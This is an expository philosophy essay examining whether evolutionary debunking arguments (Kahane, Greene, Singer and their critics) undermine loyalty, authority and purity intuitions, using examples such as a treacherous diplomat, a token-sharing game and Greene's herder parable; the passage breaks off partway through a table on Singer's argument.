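# Do the evolutionary origins of loyalty, authority and purity intuitions undermine them?

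## Binding intuitions and how a debunking argument works

Many people judge it wrong to betray one's group, defy a legitimate authority or do something degrading, even when nobody is harmed. Psychologists who follow Jonathan Haidt call these judgements *binding intuitions* because they tie people into groups. Some philosophers and scientists think that such intuitions took shape among small, competing bands of early humans, and that this history gives people in large, mixed societies a reason to distrust them. Whether it does depends partly on psychology and prehistory, and partly on when learning the cause of a belief gives someone a reason to drop it.

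Many people would call a diplomat a traitor, and mean it as a moral charge, if she sold her country's negotiating position to a rival government, even if the rival already had it and the sale changed nothing. A son might call his father an old fool in front of the guests at a family wedding, then walk off when his father asks him to sit down. A man whose toe has been amputated might take it home, cook it and eat it, alone and with no ill effects. The diplomat offends against loyalty, the son against authority, and the man who eats his toe against purity. People differ in how strongly they react, and some will feel little about the son. But anyone who does react will probably notice that the verdict came before any reason for it.

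That order of events makes the reaction an intuition. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, use Haidt's definition of an intuition as an evaluative feeling about someone's character or conduct that appears suddenly, with no awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred a conclusion. In the debate over debunking, a moral intuition can be defined simply as a moral judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning and that the person does not infer from a principle she already holds. Someone who condemns the diplomat only because she thinks all employees should keep their contracts has inferred her judgement, so it is not an intuition in this sense.

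The definition leaves open where an intuition comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, a quick, emotional verdict may still be shaped by earlier reflection. Haidt himself, however, thinks that people reason about morals mostly after the fact, to defend a verdict to others, more like lawyers than scientists.

### Moral foundations theory

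The grouping of loyalty, authority and purity comes from *moral foundations theory*, which Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out in 2004. They compared morality to taste. People everywhere have the same five kinds of taste receptor, but their cuisines differ widely. Haidt and Joseph looked for the moral equivalent of the receptors: concerns that turn up in moral codes around the world and for which biologists already had an evolutionary explanation. Their five best candidates were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (called sanctity in some versions of the theory).

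Graham and colleagues propose that each of these foundations evolved in response to a problem that recurred in ancestral life. Care helped parents protect children who stay helpless for years. Fairness helped people profit from exchange with partners who might cheat. Loyalty helped them form coalitions that held together against rivals. Authority helped them build useful relationships with those above and below them in a hierarchy. Purity, which grows out of disgust, helped them avoid infection, a danger that increased as hominins left the trees, lived in denser groups and ate scavenged meat.

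Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean organized in advance of experience, like a first draft that a culture then edits, so the theory does not require that anyone is born with finished moral opinions. They describe a girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and as an adult starts to bow without thinking when she meets a respected politician. A girl from a secular American family begins with the same draft but may grow up with hardly any feel for hierarchy.

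Care and fairness are the *individualizing* foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the *binding* foundations. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, keep these terms but divide fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward in line with contribution). The older questionnaire for measuring the foundations includes a statement that isolates purity rather well: "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed."

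The split between binding and individualizing intuitions is reasonably firm in some places and less so in others. Atari and colleagues report an earlier comparison in which American answers fell into two disconnected clusters, care with fairness and loyalty with authority and purity, whereas Iranian answers formed one denser web. *Remapping the foundations of morality*, a 2021 re-analysis of the older questionnaire, found the same two broad groups but divided the binding group into five parts instead of three, with loyalty to clan separate from loyalty to country. "Binding" is therefore a usable label for a family of intuitions, though psychologists still disagree about exactly which intuitions belong to it.

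The label "binding" also describes what the intuitions do for groups, not why they evolved. Of the three proposed origins, only loyalty's is directly about rivalry between groups. On Graham and colleagues' account, authority intuitions evolved because they helped individuals handle a hierarchy, and purity intuitions because they helped individuals stay healthy. A critic who says that all three evolved to hold small rival groups together is adding to the theory's basic account and will need evidence for the addition.

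Graham and colleagues insist that their project is descriptive and that they are not trying to say what is right or good. Even if they are correct about every foundation, it doesn't follow that the diplomat did wrong, or that she didn't. We need a further argument to get from a psychological history to a conclusion about what people may reasonably believe.

### Causes and justification

The usual form of that argument is a *debunking argument*, which aims to show that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. The clearest statement of its structure comes from the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane. In outline, Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives it two premises and a conclusion:

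- **Causal premise.** Some process X explains why a person believes that p.
- **Epistemic premise.** X is an *off-track* process: it produces beliefs without regard to whether they are true.
- **Conclusion.** The person's belief that p is unjustified.

Suppose a voter cannot decide whether the mayor takes bribes, so she flips a coin and believes the result. The flip explains her belief, and the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the mayor was honest. Both premises of a debunking argument hold here, and the belief is clearly unjustified.

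A pill is a closer comparison with evolution, because the person need not know about it. Suppose someone secretly gives the voter a pill that makes everyone who swallows it feel certain that the mayor takes bribes. Her certainty feels like any other. Philosophers disagree about whether her belief is justified while she remains ignorant of the pill, but Kahane thinks that on any plausible view it is no longer justified once she finds out. Her discovery is an *undermining defeater*, which is information that removes the support for a belief without counting directly against it. The evolutionary debunker thinks that people with strong feelings about traitors are in the voter's position, with natural selection in place of the pill.

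One objection is that this commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing, and he agrees that it would be absurd to reject the ideas on that ground. Even true beliefs have causes. Evolution presumably explains why people can see where a cliff ends, but this doesn't discredit eyesight, because any plausible account of how eyes evolved has to mention that they detect cliffs accurately. A causal explanation undermines a belief only if the epistemic premise also holds, meaning that the process that produced the belief has no such connection with the truth.

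The causal premise must also be strict, in that the off-track process must explain the belief in a way that leaves no room for the evidence to influence it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but his musical shortcomings do not count against relativity, because the evidence could still shape his belief in it. Similarly, if illness produced Marx's first thoughts on alienation but good reasons sustained them afterwards, their origin would hardly matter. Kahane contrasts this with rationalization, where the same off-track influence also shapes the reasons the person gives for the belief.

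Haidt claims that people reason like lawyers, defending moral conclusions they have already reached by intuition. If he is right about most moral reasoning, even a patriot's thoughtful defence of loyalty may only be a product of the same process that the debunker questions. If he has overstated the claim, many binding judgements may by now rest on reasons that the debunking argument does not address.

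Accounts differ on how much evidence the causal premise needs. Kahane calls it an extremely ambitious empirical claim and says that existing evolutionary explanations fall far short of establishing it, but he allows that it may be enough to show that an off-track explanation is significantly more plausible than a truth-tracking one. Where evolution explains a moral belief only in part, he thinks we should lower its justification in proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that the debunking explanation be correct and that morally blind causes account for the belief completely, leaving no role for a grasp of good reasons. I suspect that much of the disagreement about binding intuitions comes down to which standard people have in mind.

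Even a fully successful debunking argument removes a reason for holding a belief without showing that the belief is false. The voter has lost her reason for thinking that the mayor takes bribes, but he may in fact take them, and she has gained no reason to think him honest. Likewise, debunking the intuition about the diplomat does not show that selling secrets is permissible, and the opposite intuition, that harmless disloyalty is nobody's business, may also have a debunking explanation. Derek Parfit, whom Kahane discusses, thought that an evolutionary explanation cancels only one piece of evidence for an attitude, the fact that everybody shares it, since everybody would share it whether or not it was justified. Kahane replies that it can do more, because some beliefs have no other support.

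The voter can look for independent reasons in the town's accounts. With moral beliefs, independent reasons tend to run out sooner. Kahane's example is the belief that pain is bad in itself, for which it is hard to imagine a further argument. Independent reasons often support only part of a binding intuition. Most treason endangers people, and debunking loyalty does not affect that objection to treason. It threatens the remaining conviction that the diplomat did wrong although her sale changed nothing, which seems to rest on intuition alone. Deriving a general principle of patriotism from a range of cases like hers would not help, because if the intuitions about the cases are suspect, a principle built from them is suspect too.

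### Origin, mismatch and track record

People who distrust binding intuitions usually offer several considerations at once. These need different evidence, and one can fail while the others hold, though they are easily mistaken for a single argument.

The *argument from origin* is Kahane's schema with natural selection as the off-track process. Dispositions to honour loyalty spread because of their effects on survival and reproduction, and they would have spread just the same if loyalty had no moral importance. It makes little difference to this argument which evolutionary story is true. Kahane points out that if a disposition arose through random genetic drift, the case against it would be stronger, since drift is even more like flipping a coin. He also notes that the argument assumes something debunkers tend to overlook, namely that there is a moral truth independent of human attitudes for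 the process to track. A philosopher who denies this has no reason to accept the argument.

The *argument from mismatch* depends heavily on the details of the evolutionary story. A mismatch arises when a trait that worked where it evolved misfires in a changed environment. Graham and colleagues distinguish the *original triggers* that a foundation evolved to detect from the *current triggers* that set it off today. For loyalty, they list threats to one's group as the original trigger, and sports teams and nations as current ones. For purity, the original triggers include waste products and diseased people, and the current ones include immigration and "deviant sexuality". A critic can say that a response that evolved to deal with contagion should not guide anyone's view of immigrants.

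But an intuition that responds to a new trigger is not necessarily mistaken. On the same account, care began as a response to the cries of one's own child. It now responds to baby seals and to newspaper stories about distant strangers, and few people regard concern for those strangers as a malfunction. So the critic has to show that the response goes wrong in its new setting, and to say what it meant for the response to work in the old one. If working meant only leaving more descendants, the change of setting is not evidence about moral reliability. If it meant something morally worthwhile, such as keeping the peace within a band, then the critic has granted the intuition some moral credit in its original setting, contrary to the argument from origin. The critic can hold both views, but only with some adjustment.

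The *argument from track record* needs no evolutionary premise. We can distrust an intuition that has often been wrong without knowing its origin, just as we can distrust a thermometer that has often been wrong without knowing who built it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological experiments in which people who feel disgust or stress condemn others more harshly, and suggests that experimental work could support the hypothesis that moral condemnation of homosexuality stems from projected disgust. But counting a past condemnation as an error requires a standard other than the intuition being judged, and in practice critics mostly take that standard from care and fairness. A defender of purity may accept that standard in the case of homosexuality, as many now do, and still dispute the other alleged errors or ask how often the intuition was right.

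Each of these arguments can target more or fewer beliefs. *Selective debunking* discredits some moral beliefs and leaves others standing, while *global debunking* targets all of them. Sharon Street, for example, argues from evolution against objective moral truth, and Richard Joyce argues from it against moral knowledge. The case against binding intuitions is normally selective, since the people who make it want to keep care and fairness, so they need to explain what makes those different. This is difficult for the argument from origin, because moral foundations theory gives care the same kind of history as loyalty: each helped our ancestors handle a recurring problem, and those who handled it well had an advantage. Critics call this the *overreach objection*, that a selective argument, applied consistently, would also discredit beliefs its author means to keep. The arguments from mismatch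 and track record make it easier to justify a distinction, since some intuitions may be further removed than others from the conditions in which they evolved, or may have a worse history of error.

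## The argument from mismatch: group morality in a world of many groups

Joshua Greene, a philosopher turned neuroscientist at Harvard, gave the argument from mismatch what is probably its best-known form in *Moral Tribes* (Greene 2013), which opens with a parable. Four tribes of herders live around a forest. The eastern tribe allows every family the same number of sheep, and the western tribe allows bigger families bigger flocks. Northerners own fenced plots, which they buy, sell and inherit, while southerners hold land and animals in common. Each tribe has its quarrels, but it has a council of elders and gets by. Then the forest burns down, grass grows in its place, and all four tribes move in. A southern sheep strays onto a northerner's field, the northerner demands a fee for returning it, the southerners refuse to pay, and after a few rounds of revenge people are burning down buildings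 with children inside.

The herders in the story all have morals. They fight for their families and friends as well as for themselves, and they would be ashamed to fight dishonourably. Greene thinks they fight because each tribe brings its own moral common sense to the new pastures. He calls this the *Tragedy of Commonsense Morality*, after the *Tragedy of the Commons*, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. In Hardin's story the herders share one pasture. Each gains the full price of any animal she adds but bears only a fraction of the damage, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

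Greene distinguishes two problems, "Me versus Us" and "Us versus Them". He thinks moral emotions evolved to solve Me versus Us. Herders who care about one another and get angry at cheats will limit their flocks. But the same emotions attach people to a particular group and its way of doing things, and so help cause Us versus Them. Greene grants that groups have always fought, but says that for most of history this was a tactical problem, not a moral one, and that the wish to settle such conflicts on terms everyone could accept is recent.

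### An illustration with tokens

An invented example shows how one disposition can solve the problem inside a group and cause it between groups. Four people each hold 10 tokens. Whatever they put into a common pot doubles, and all four share it equally, including anyone who put in nothing. If all four put in everything, the pot grows to 80 and each ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot grows to 60, the three end with 15 each, and the free-rider ends with 25.

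Now suppose that two such groups want the same prize, worth 60. If only one group fights for it, that group takes everything. If both fight or neither does, they split it. Any group that fights loses 20 by doing so.

| Who chooses, and what | Result if the others cooperate | Result if the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| A member pays into the pot | 20 | 5 |
| A member holds back | 25 | 10 |
| A group stays peaceful | 30 | 0 |
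| A group fights | 40 | 10 |

A member gains 5 tokens by holding back, whatever the others do, and a group gains 10 by fighting, whatever the other group does. Loyalty remedies free-riding because people who would be ashamed to let the group down will contribute. But the same people will also contribute to a fight, because fighting is better for their group. So both groups fight, and each ends with 10 tokens when it could have had 30. Greene describes tribalism as essentially selfishness at the group level, and the two halves of the table have the same structure.

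Loyalty can still leave people better off. Suppose that disloyal groups never fight, because no member will pay for it. A member of a disloyal group then gets 10 tokens from the pot game and a quarter of 30 from the contest, or 17.5 in all. A member of a loyal group gets 20 and a quarter of 10, or 22.5, even with the war included. But if the prize is instead 200 and fighting costs 60, the loyal end with 30 tokens and the disloyal with 35. In both versions, people do best if they contribute within their own group and don't fight other groups. How much harm loyalty does between groups therefore depends on the stakes, which is one reason Greene worries about weapons of mass destruction and environmental damage.

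Greene's herders also disagree about what a fair division would be, which the tokens don't capture. One tribe arrives on the new pastures believing that its god has promised it the land. To its members, splitting the land would look like giving up half of what is theirs. An agreement to share works only if both sides can see it as fair, and their moral common sense may prevent that.

### The No Cognitive Miracles Principle

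Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are quick and efficient but inflexible. Manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slow but can deal with new situations. Greene uses this comparison to argue that people should sometimes distrust their gut reactions.

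1. Automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them.
2. The results of trial and error can reach an automatic response in only three ways: through genes, through culture, or through personal experience. Greene's examples are the fear of snakes, which we may inherit; the fear of guns, which people can pick up from others without ever having been shot at; and the fear of hot stoves, which a child learns by touching one.
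3. Some moral problems are *unfamiliar*, meaning problems "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience".
4. If people had reliably good instincts about such problems, it would be a "cognitive miracle", because nothing could have supplied the instincts with the information they needed.
5. So when a moral problem is unfamiliar, people should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning.

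The last step is the *No Cognitive Miracles Principle*. To apply it, people need a way to recognize unfamiliar problems, and Greene offers two signs as grounds for an educated guess. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, as climate change and global terrorism do, or if people disagree about what to do despite agreeing on the non-moral facts.

This argument is more modest than the debunking arguments in Kahane's schema. Greene only has to show that the process behind an intuition lacks the information for a certain kind of problem, not that it is off-track in general. The same feeling of loyalty could then be a good guide among friends and a bad one in a trade war. The argument also concludes only that people should rely less on the feeling, not that they should give it no weight.

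Greene also claims that judgements about rights and duties come mostly from the automatic settings, while those weighing overall harms and benefits come mostly from manual mode. He concludes that on unfamiliar problems we should lean towards *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. His evidence is mainly brain imaging of people considering moral dilemmas, and other researchers dispute it. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, report that many cognitive scientists reject the two-process theory on empirical grounds. But a critic of binding intuitions doesn't need most of this, because intuitions are automatic by definition, whatever brain imaging shows about judgements of rights and duties.

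### Loyalty, authority and purity on the new pastures

On Greene's view, our feelings about loyalty should be most reliable among people who know one another and share work and risks. Disapproval of someone who abandons a friend in trouble is probably reliable, but the feeling that one's own country should cut its carbon emissions last is much less so. Greene thinks many political disagreements are really about how far "us" extends. At a debate during the 2012 Republican primary campaign, the moderator asked Ron Paul who should pay to treat an uninsured man in a coma. Paul answered that neighbours, friends and churches should look after him. On Greene's reading, Paul doesn't reject helping others, but he wants people to do it within smaller groups than a national insurance scheme would.

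Greene observes that some tribes give special authority to particular gods, leaders, texts or practices, which he calls "proper nouns". For example, he says, many American Christians want all Americans to pledge allegiance to "one nation under God", meaning their own God and not Vishnu. The feeling that people should defer to their elders settles disputes within a tribe, because everyone has the same elders, but in a dispute between tribes it leads each side to defer to different elders and so to opposite conclusions.

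Purity rules also cause conflict between groups, though less than one might expect. In Greene's parable, one of the later arrivals on the new pastures flies into a rage because a neighbour bares her earlobes in front of his sons, and she can't see what she has done wrong. But Greene notes that tribes in developed countries mostly don't impose their more arbitrary rules on outsiders. Orthodox Jews, for example, don't expect anyone else to give up lobster. The rules that do cause public conflict tend to concern sex and death, such as those on gay marriage, abortion and assisted suicide. Greene suggests this is because sex and death affect how fast a tribe grows. Moral foundations theory, by contrast, traces purity to the avoidance of infection. These accounts imply different functions for purity intuitions, so a critic who thinks the intuitions misfire today has to choose between the accounts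 or combine them.

Greene rejects social conservatism partly for these reasons. He thinks social conservatives direct their loyalty, deference and reverence towards their own tribe's authorities and sacred things, which the rest of the world does not share. He grants that conservatives are good at building close, supportive communities, but he doesn't accept Haidt's view that this gives liberals a reason to meet them halfway on moral questions.

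A conservative could reply that binding intuitions can also be general. Someone may feel that it is wrong to desecrate any shrine, including one that belongs to a religion she thinks false, and may respect a foreigner for being loyal to his own country. Intuitions like these don't set tribes against each other, and they may help keep the peace. But they don't settle a dispute between two religions that claim the same hill.

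Greene's four original tribes disagree mainly about fairness, which is also awkward for his argument. They divide over whether sheep should go to families equally, by need, or by what each family has earned or inherited, and they shed blood over this before any dispute about earlobes arises. In the parable, then, fairness intuitions cause conflict between groups just as binding ones do. Binding intuitions differ in that they often favour a particular group or authority by name, whereas a rule such as equal shares can at least apply to everyone.

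### What counts as unfamiliar

The principle is only as useful as the notion of an unfamiliar problem. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, considers several definitions and rejects them all. If a problem is unfamiliar only when we have no ready-made responses to it at all, then hardly anything is unfamiliar, because even a first-time driver relies on evolved hand-eye coordination and years of riding in cars. If a problem is unfamiliar whenever it calls for some conscious effort, then nearly everything is, since no two decisions arise in exactly the same circumstances. A threshold in between looks arbitrary and would vary from person to person. For example, the daughter of climate scientists may have thought about future generations since childhood, while her friend, a philosophy student, is new to the subject.

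Dale then considers equating familiar problems with Me versus Us and unfamiliar ones with Us versus Them. He finds this promising, because evolution probably equipped people to cooperate within groups but did little to help them cooperate between groups. But he thinks it fails because of culture. Almost every society now has settled views on foreign poverty and terrorism, and an automatic response that comes from culture counts as much as one that comes from genes. Dale concludes that we should abandon the notion of unfamiliarity.

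Part of this criticism is easy to answer. Greene's principle is comparative, so it needs only degrees of familiarity, not a sharp threshold. Dale also tends to treat having met or discussed a problem as familiarity with it, whereas Greene's definition requires *adequate* experience. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, had already explained that people acquire good intuitions only if they learn from a representative set of cases and get feedback that matches the values they want to serve. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not through the ice in Manitoba. By this standard, years of arguing about global poverty give hardly any training, because people who argue about it don't find out whether their intuitions were right.

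This is close to a practical rule from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill quotes in his lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles*. Hogarth advises people to trust an intuition when their past experience is representative of the case at hand and has brought plenty of valid feedback, and otherwise to be careful. But Butterfill argues that whether a situation looks new is a poor guide to whether an automatic response will fail. People who have never seen a cartoon can easily follow the movements in one, because the fast processes that track objects work on principles that also apply to cartoons. To know which moral problems are really unfamiliar, we would need to know how the moral processes work, and he doubts that we do.

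The diplomat who sells her country's position illustrates the difficulty. Embassies and negotiating positions are recent inventions, but betrayal of trust is very old. In another set of notes, *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, Butterfill points out that an unfamiliar case can consist entirely of familiar parts. To show that the case as a whole is familiar, one would have to identify the important parts and show that combining them adds nothing new. A defender of loyalty could try to do this for the diplomat, but it would be harder for a case in which the betrayed "group" is several hundred million people who have never met.

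### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

Greene's two conditions also show why the word "unfamiliar" can mislead here. People have a great deal of experience with rival groups, but their feedback measures only how well their own side did. In the token contest, if one group fights and the other stays peaceful, the first gets 40 tokens and the second gets nothing. If each group learns from its own results, both will learn to fight. Greene makes a similar point when he says that in conflicts between tribes, training may simply reinforce tribal differences.

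But if the complaint is about bad feedback, the critic has to say what good feedback would be. Greene says that it must match the values of whoever is doing the evaluating. Someone who cares only about her own group could reply that her loyalty was trained well. Greene's answer is utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's happiness equally, which he offers as a "common currency" for weighing the values of competing tribes. A defender of loyalty is unlikely to accept that starting point, but in some conflicts the critic doesn't need it. When both groups fight, each ends with 10 tokens instead of 30, so each does worse by its own measure. The critic needs an impartial standard only where one side wins, because the winners get 40 tokens and have no complaint.

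Culture may already have corrected some of these responses. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that emotional intuitions come from flexible learning systems and, unlike reflexes, can express a lifetime of experience. The evidence on cooperation loosely fits this view. When researchers ran versions of the pot game in sixteen cities, people in Boston and Copenhagen earned more by cooperating than people in Riyadh and Athens did, according to Greene, who warns against reading this as a ranking of cultures. Responses differ so much from city to city that culture probably has a good deal to do with them. Greene also thinks that over the past few centuries many people have come to believe that no tribe deserves special privileges. Loyalty could change in the same way. A soldier trained under the laws of war, for example, may feel that shooting a prisoner would disgrace her own army, so that her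 loyalty protects an enemy.

In his reply to Railton, Greene concedes that learning plays the dominant role in the intuitions he has studied most closely, those about directly harming someone, and he moves away from his earlier suggestion that a specialized, innate response produces them. But he says that this may do little to vindicate them, since genes, culture and personal learning are all forms of trial and error and can all go wrong in the same ways. This seems right, and it means that a critic of a particular loyalty has to show how people acquired it and what, if anything, corrected it along the way. The soldier's loyalty has had correction from outside her group, but Greene's suspicion is reasonable for a loyalty that has met only approval from fellow members, even if evolution had nothing to do with it.

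Greene's other sign of unfamiliarity, persistent disagreement, is less useful here. He argues that when two informed parties disagree about what to do, at least one of them has mistaken intuitions, and that if they can't tell which, both should distrust their own. Dale answers that people disagree about familiar problems too. Disagreement also casts doubt on more than the binding intuitions. If conservatives and liberals disagree about whether a harmless but degrading act is wrong, the liberal's feeling that it is nobody's business is as suspect as the conservative's disgust.

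### Whether the science does any work

A different worry is that the psychology contributes nothing to the argument. *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott 2016) develops this worry from an example about incest that Greene uses to show how science can challenge a moral value directly. Joe and Jane, a brother and sister who grew up apart, meet as adults and fall in love, and they take precautions against having children. Many people feel inclined to condemn them. Greene argues that if this inclination evolved to prevent birth defects, if birth defects are not a special issue in their case, and if we have no other reason to condemn them, then we ought not to condemn them.

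Lott thinks the argument depends almost entirely on the clause about additional reasons. If we can point to something that makes all incest wrong, such as damage to important family boundaries, the condemnation has a justification, and the origin of the feeling doesn't matter. If we can't, we should probably stop condemning Joe and Jane, and we could have reached that conclusion without knowing anything about evolution. Lott says the evolutionary story might at most prompt us to look for a justification, and we could do that without it.

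Greene anticipated a similar objection. He replied that the clause only rules out ways of avoiding the debunking argument, so that the argument applies to the emotional response alone. Lott calls this a mistake because, in his view, an emotional response alone was never a justification.

This last claim is decisive. If a bare intuition is no evidence at all, Lott is right that no science is needed to discredit one. But many philosophers treat an intuition as some evidence for what it seems to reveal, at least until a reason for doubt turns up, much as people trust their eyesight without first proving that it works. On that view, a reason to think that the intuition comes from bad training does weaken the evidence. Lott's stricter view would also be hard to apply consistently. If we ask why we should care about the further values to which he appeals, we may eventually have no answer except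 that they seem worth caring about.

Lott does reply to a version of this point. Greene suspects that philosophers who defend moral rules are mostly organizing their gut reactions, and he cites an experiment on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm we intend is harder to justify than harm we merely foresee. Philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine when they first read a case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, than when they first read a case in which someone pushes a man in front of it. Lott answers that some philosophers give reasons for the doctrine that do more than summarize reactions to cases. Warren Quinn, for example, argues that people who use others as material for their own plans violate an ideal of community among equals. Lott says Greene's data don't show that gut reactions produced that ideal.

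Defenders of loyalty can follow Quinn's example. They might argue that people who have relied on and sacrificed for one another have claims on each other that strangers lack. Outsiders can assess this reason, and it would still hold if the feeling of loyalty turned out to have a disreputable history. But it justifies loyalty to comrades and friends better than loyalty to a tribe someone was merely born into. It also leaves the diplomat's case uncertain, because her fellow citizens relied on her but her sale did them no harm.

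### Keeping intuitions for local life

Greene advises people to trust their intuitions in everyday dealings and to switch to manual mode for controversies between groups. Freiman (2015), in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, sympathizes with this division and grants for the sake of argument that the intuitions in question don't track moral truth. But he thinks Greene draws the boundary in the wrong place and underestimates what everyday dealings within a group require.

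A taxi driver and passenger in a large city will never meet again, so the passenger could run off at the end of the ride without paying. A driver who spends hours at a police station to recover a twenty-dollar fare probably loses more than she gains. If mismatch made intuitions fail, we should expect them to fail here, since in ancestral conditions most dealings were with people one would meet again. Yet most passengers pay, perhaps partly because they expect drivers to get angry enough to pursue a cheat even at a loss. Freiman points out that this anger is useful among strangers precisely because drivers treat a single encounter as if it were one of many.

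So the fact that an emotion evolved under other conditions doesn't show that it works badly now. But the example concerns anger at cheats, and Freiman's explanation of why that anger works doesn't carry over easily to binding intuitions. He says it works because nearly everyone reacts the same way, so a passenger can predict how a driver will feel by imagining himself in her place. He compares such norms to a language, which is worth keeping even if a better one is available, because everybody already speaks it. Deference to elders can play this part within a tribe, but not between tribes with different elders, because they don't share the norm.

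Freiman's other objection is that a vengeful temper deters cheats only if people believe that cheats really deserve punishment, and not only that it is useful to feel this way. Greene imagines a criminal named Art who wants to stop his partner Bud from confessing. Art could threaten to punish him, but Bud knows that punishment would be pointless once he has confessed and both have served their time. So Art programs an unstoppable robot to carry out the threat, and Bud keeps quiet. A vengeful temper works in the same way. Freiman observes that if Art regards his own anger as merely a useful device, he has in effect fitted the robot with an override button, because after the confession he will see that revenge does no good and call it off. If Bud can foresee this, the threat is empty. Greene calls the taste for justice a "useful illusion" but stops short of recommending that people believe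 cheats really deserve punishment.

The point applies fairly strongly to loyalty. In a large group one member's contribution makes no visible difference, so someone who contributes only because loyalty is useful will notice that her own contribution isn't, and may stop. The pot then depends on people who think letting the group down is wrong in itself. But in the contest over the prize, the same people will contribute to the fight and keep contributing, and there Greene wants them to be able to override their loyalty. Freiman believes that people can leave personal conduct to intuition and reserve calculation for questions about institutions. A taxi driver can probably do this, since she doesn't set transport policy while she is chasing a passenger. Soldiers, voters and diplomats face both kinds of question in a single decision, so Greene's advice to trust loyalty within a group and doubt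 it between groups is hardest to follow for the people whose loyalty matters most to other groups.

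## Loyalty: the arguments from origin and from past error

Greene would let people trust their loyalty within their own group but doubt it when dealing with other groups. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer is suspicious of it in both cases. Most people think it right to look after "our own" first. Three decades before *Moral Tribes*, Singer argued that we have a reason to stop treating this conviction as obvious, because it evolved.

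### Why we prefer our own

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) responded to the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who had suggested that it might be time to take ethics out of the hands of philosophers and "biologicize" it. Singer thought Wilson was confusing facts with values, but he agreed that biology could undermine some moral beliefs. His main example was the preference for one's own.

Singer separates two attitudes that are both called loyalty. People may favour individual members of their group, for example by thinking that the poor of their own country have a stronger claim on them than the poor abroad. They may also be devoted to the group itself. Devotion to a nation is patriotism, which he says has little to do with helping particular fellow citizens. The diplomat whose sale changed nothing is disloyal only in the second sense.

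To explain how such attitudes could spread, Singer imagines a sabre-toothed cat attacking two early humans. If both run, the cat catches one of them. If both fight, they drive it off nine times in ten, and otherwise it kills one of them. If one runs while the other fights, the runner escapes and the fighter dies. Each is safer running, whatever the other does, so two self-interested people both run. Such pairs lose a member ten times as often as pairs who fight together. Concern for the partner would lead people to stand and fight, and so, Singer adds, would a sense that it is wrong to desert a partner in the face of danger. That sense is a loyalty intuition, and it helps people survive whether or not desertion is really wrong, as long as they can recognize egoists and refuse to hunt with them.

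Singer is more tentative about loyalty to larger groups. Early bands were sometimes isolated by geography or hostility, so selection between them could have favoured bands with devoted members. But every society gains from rewarding devotion and punishing selfishness, and he finds it hard to separate biological influences from cultural ones. He says patriotism might have spread simply because cultures that encouraged it outlasted others.

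His debunking argument is that the nearly universal belief that people should put their own first loses its credibility as a self-evident moral truth once we understand it as an expression of kin selection. Kin selection is the spread of genes that make animals help their relatives. But the passage begins with preference for one's own community and ends with the family, which is a different case. A random fellow citizen shares hardly more of one's genes than a foreigner does, so kin selection does not explain patriotism directly, and the argument has to rely on the less certain story about groups or on culture. If societies promoted patriotism because it helped them win wars, the belief would have spread just as well even if it were false.

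In 1981 Singer did not think there was a moral truth that such beliefs could get wrong. He imagined having $500 that he could spend on a family holiday or give to a project for poor farmers in Valod, in India. Learning that his genes incline him towards his family would not settle what to do, he wrote, because he makes the decision, not his genes. He held that we choose our ethical premises rather than find them in our biology. At that stage his argument could only undermine the claim that the preference for one's own is self-evident. In the preface to the 2011 edition, however, he says he has become more open to objective truth in ethics, and his later versions of the argument depend on there being such truth.

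### The principle that is supposed to escape

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) gives an evolutionary explanation for David Hume's observation that people love others for their qualities, their favours or their connection to the person who loves them, but not merely for being human. He argues that selection between species is too slow and rare to have much effect, so nobody's ancestors gained an advantage by caring about others simply because they were human. He now says that early humans struggled with each other much more often than with sabre-toothed tigers. On his account, evolution could produce family feeling, gratitude for favours and devotion to a small group, but not general benevolence.

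Singer argues that because evolution would not have given us concern for all human beings, the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, whoever the five are, is probably not a product of evolution. He suggests that it may be a "rational intuition", like the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than another's. He admits that it is hard to say what it would mean for a moral judgement to have a rational basis, and calls his paper a sketch.

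De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, developed the sketch into an answer to a problem Sidgwick could not solve. He thought reason supported *rational egoism*, the principle that each person should pursue her own greatest good, as firmly as *universal benevolence*, the principle that the good of any one individual matters as much as the equal good of any other. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolutionary considerations break the tie. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, and Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title as theirs, both set out the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows.

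| Step | The claim it rests on |
|---|---|
| Selection would lead people to see more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, simply because the children are theirs. | Parents who think this do more for their children, and more of those children survive to reproduce. |
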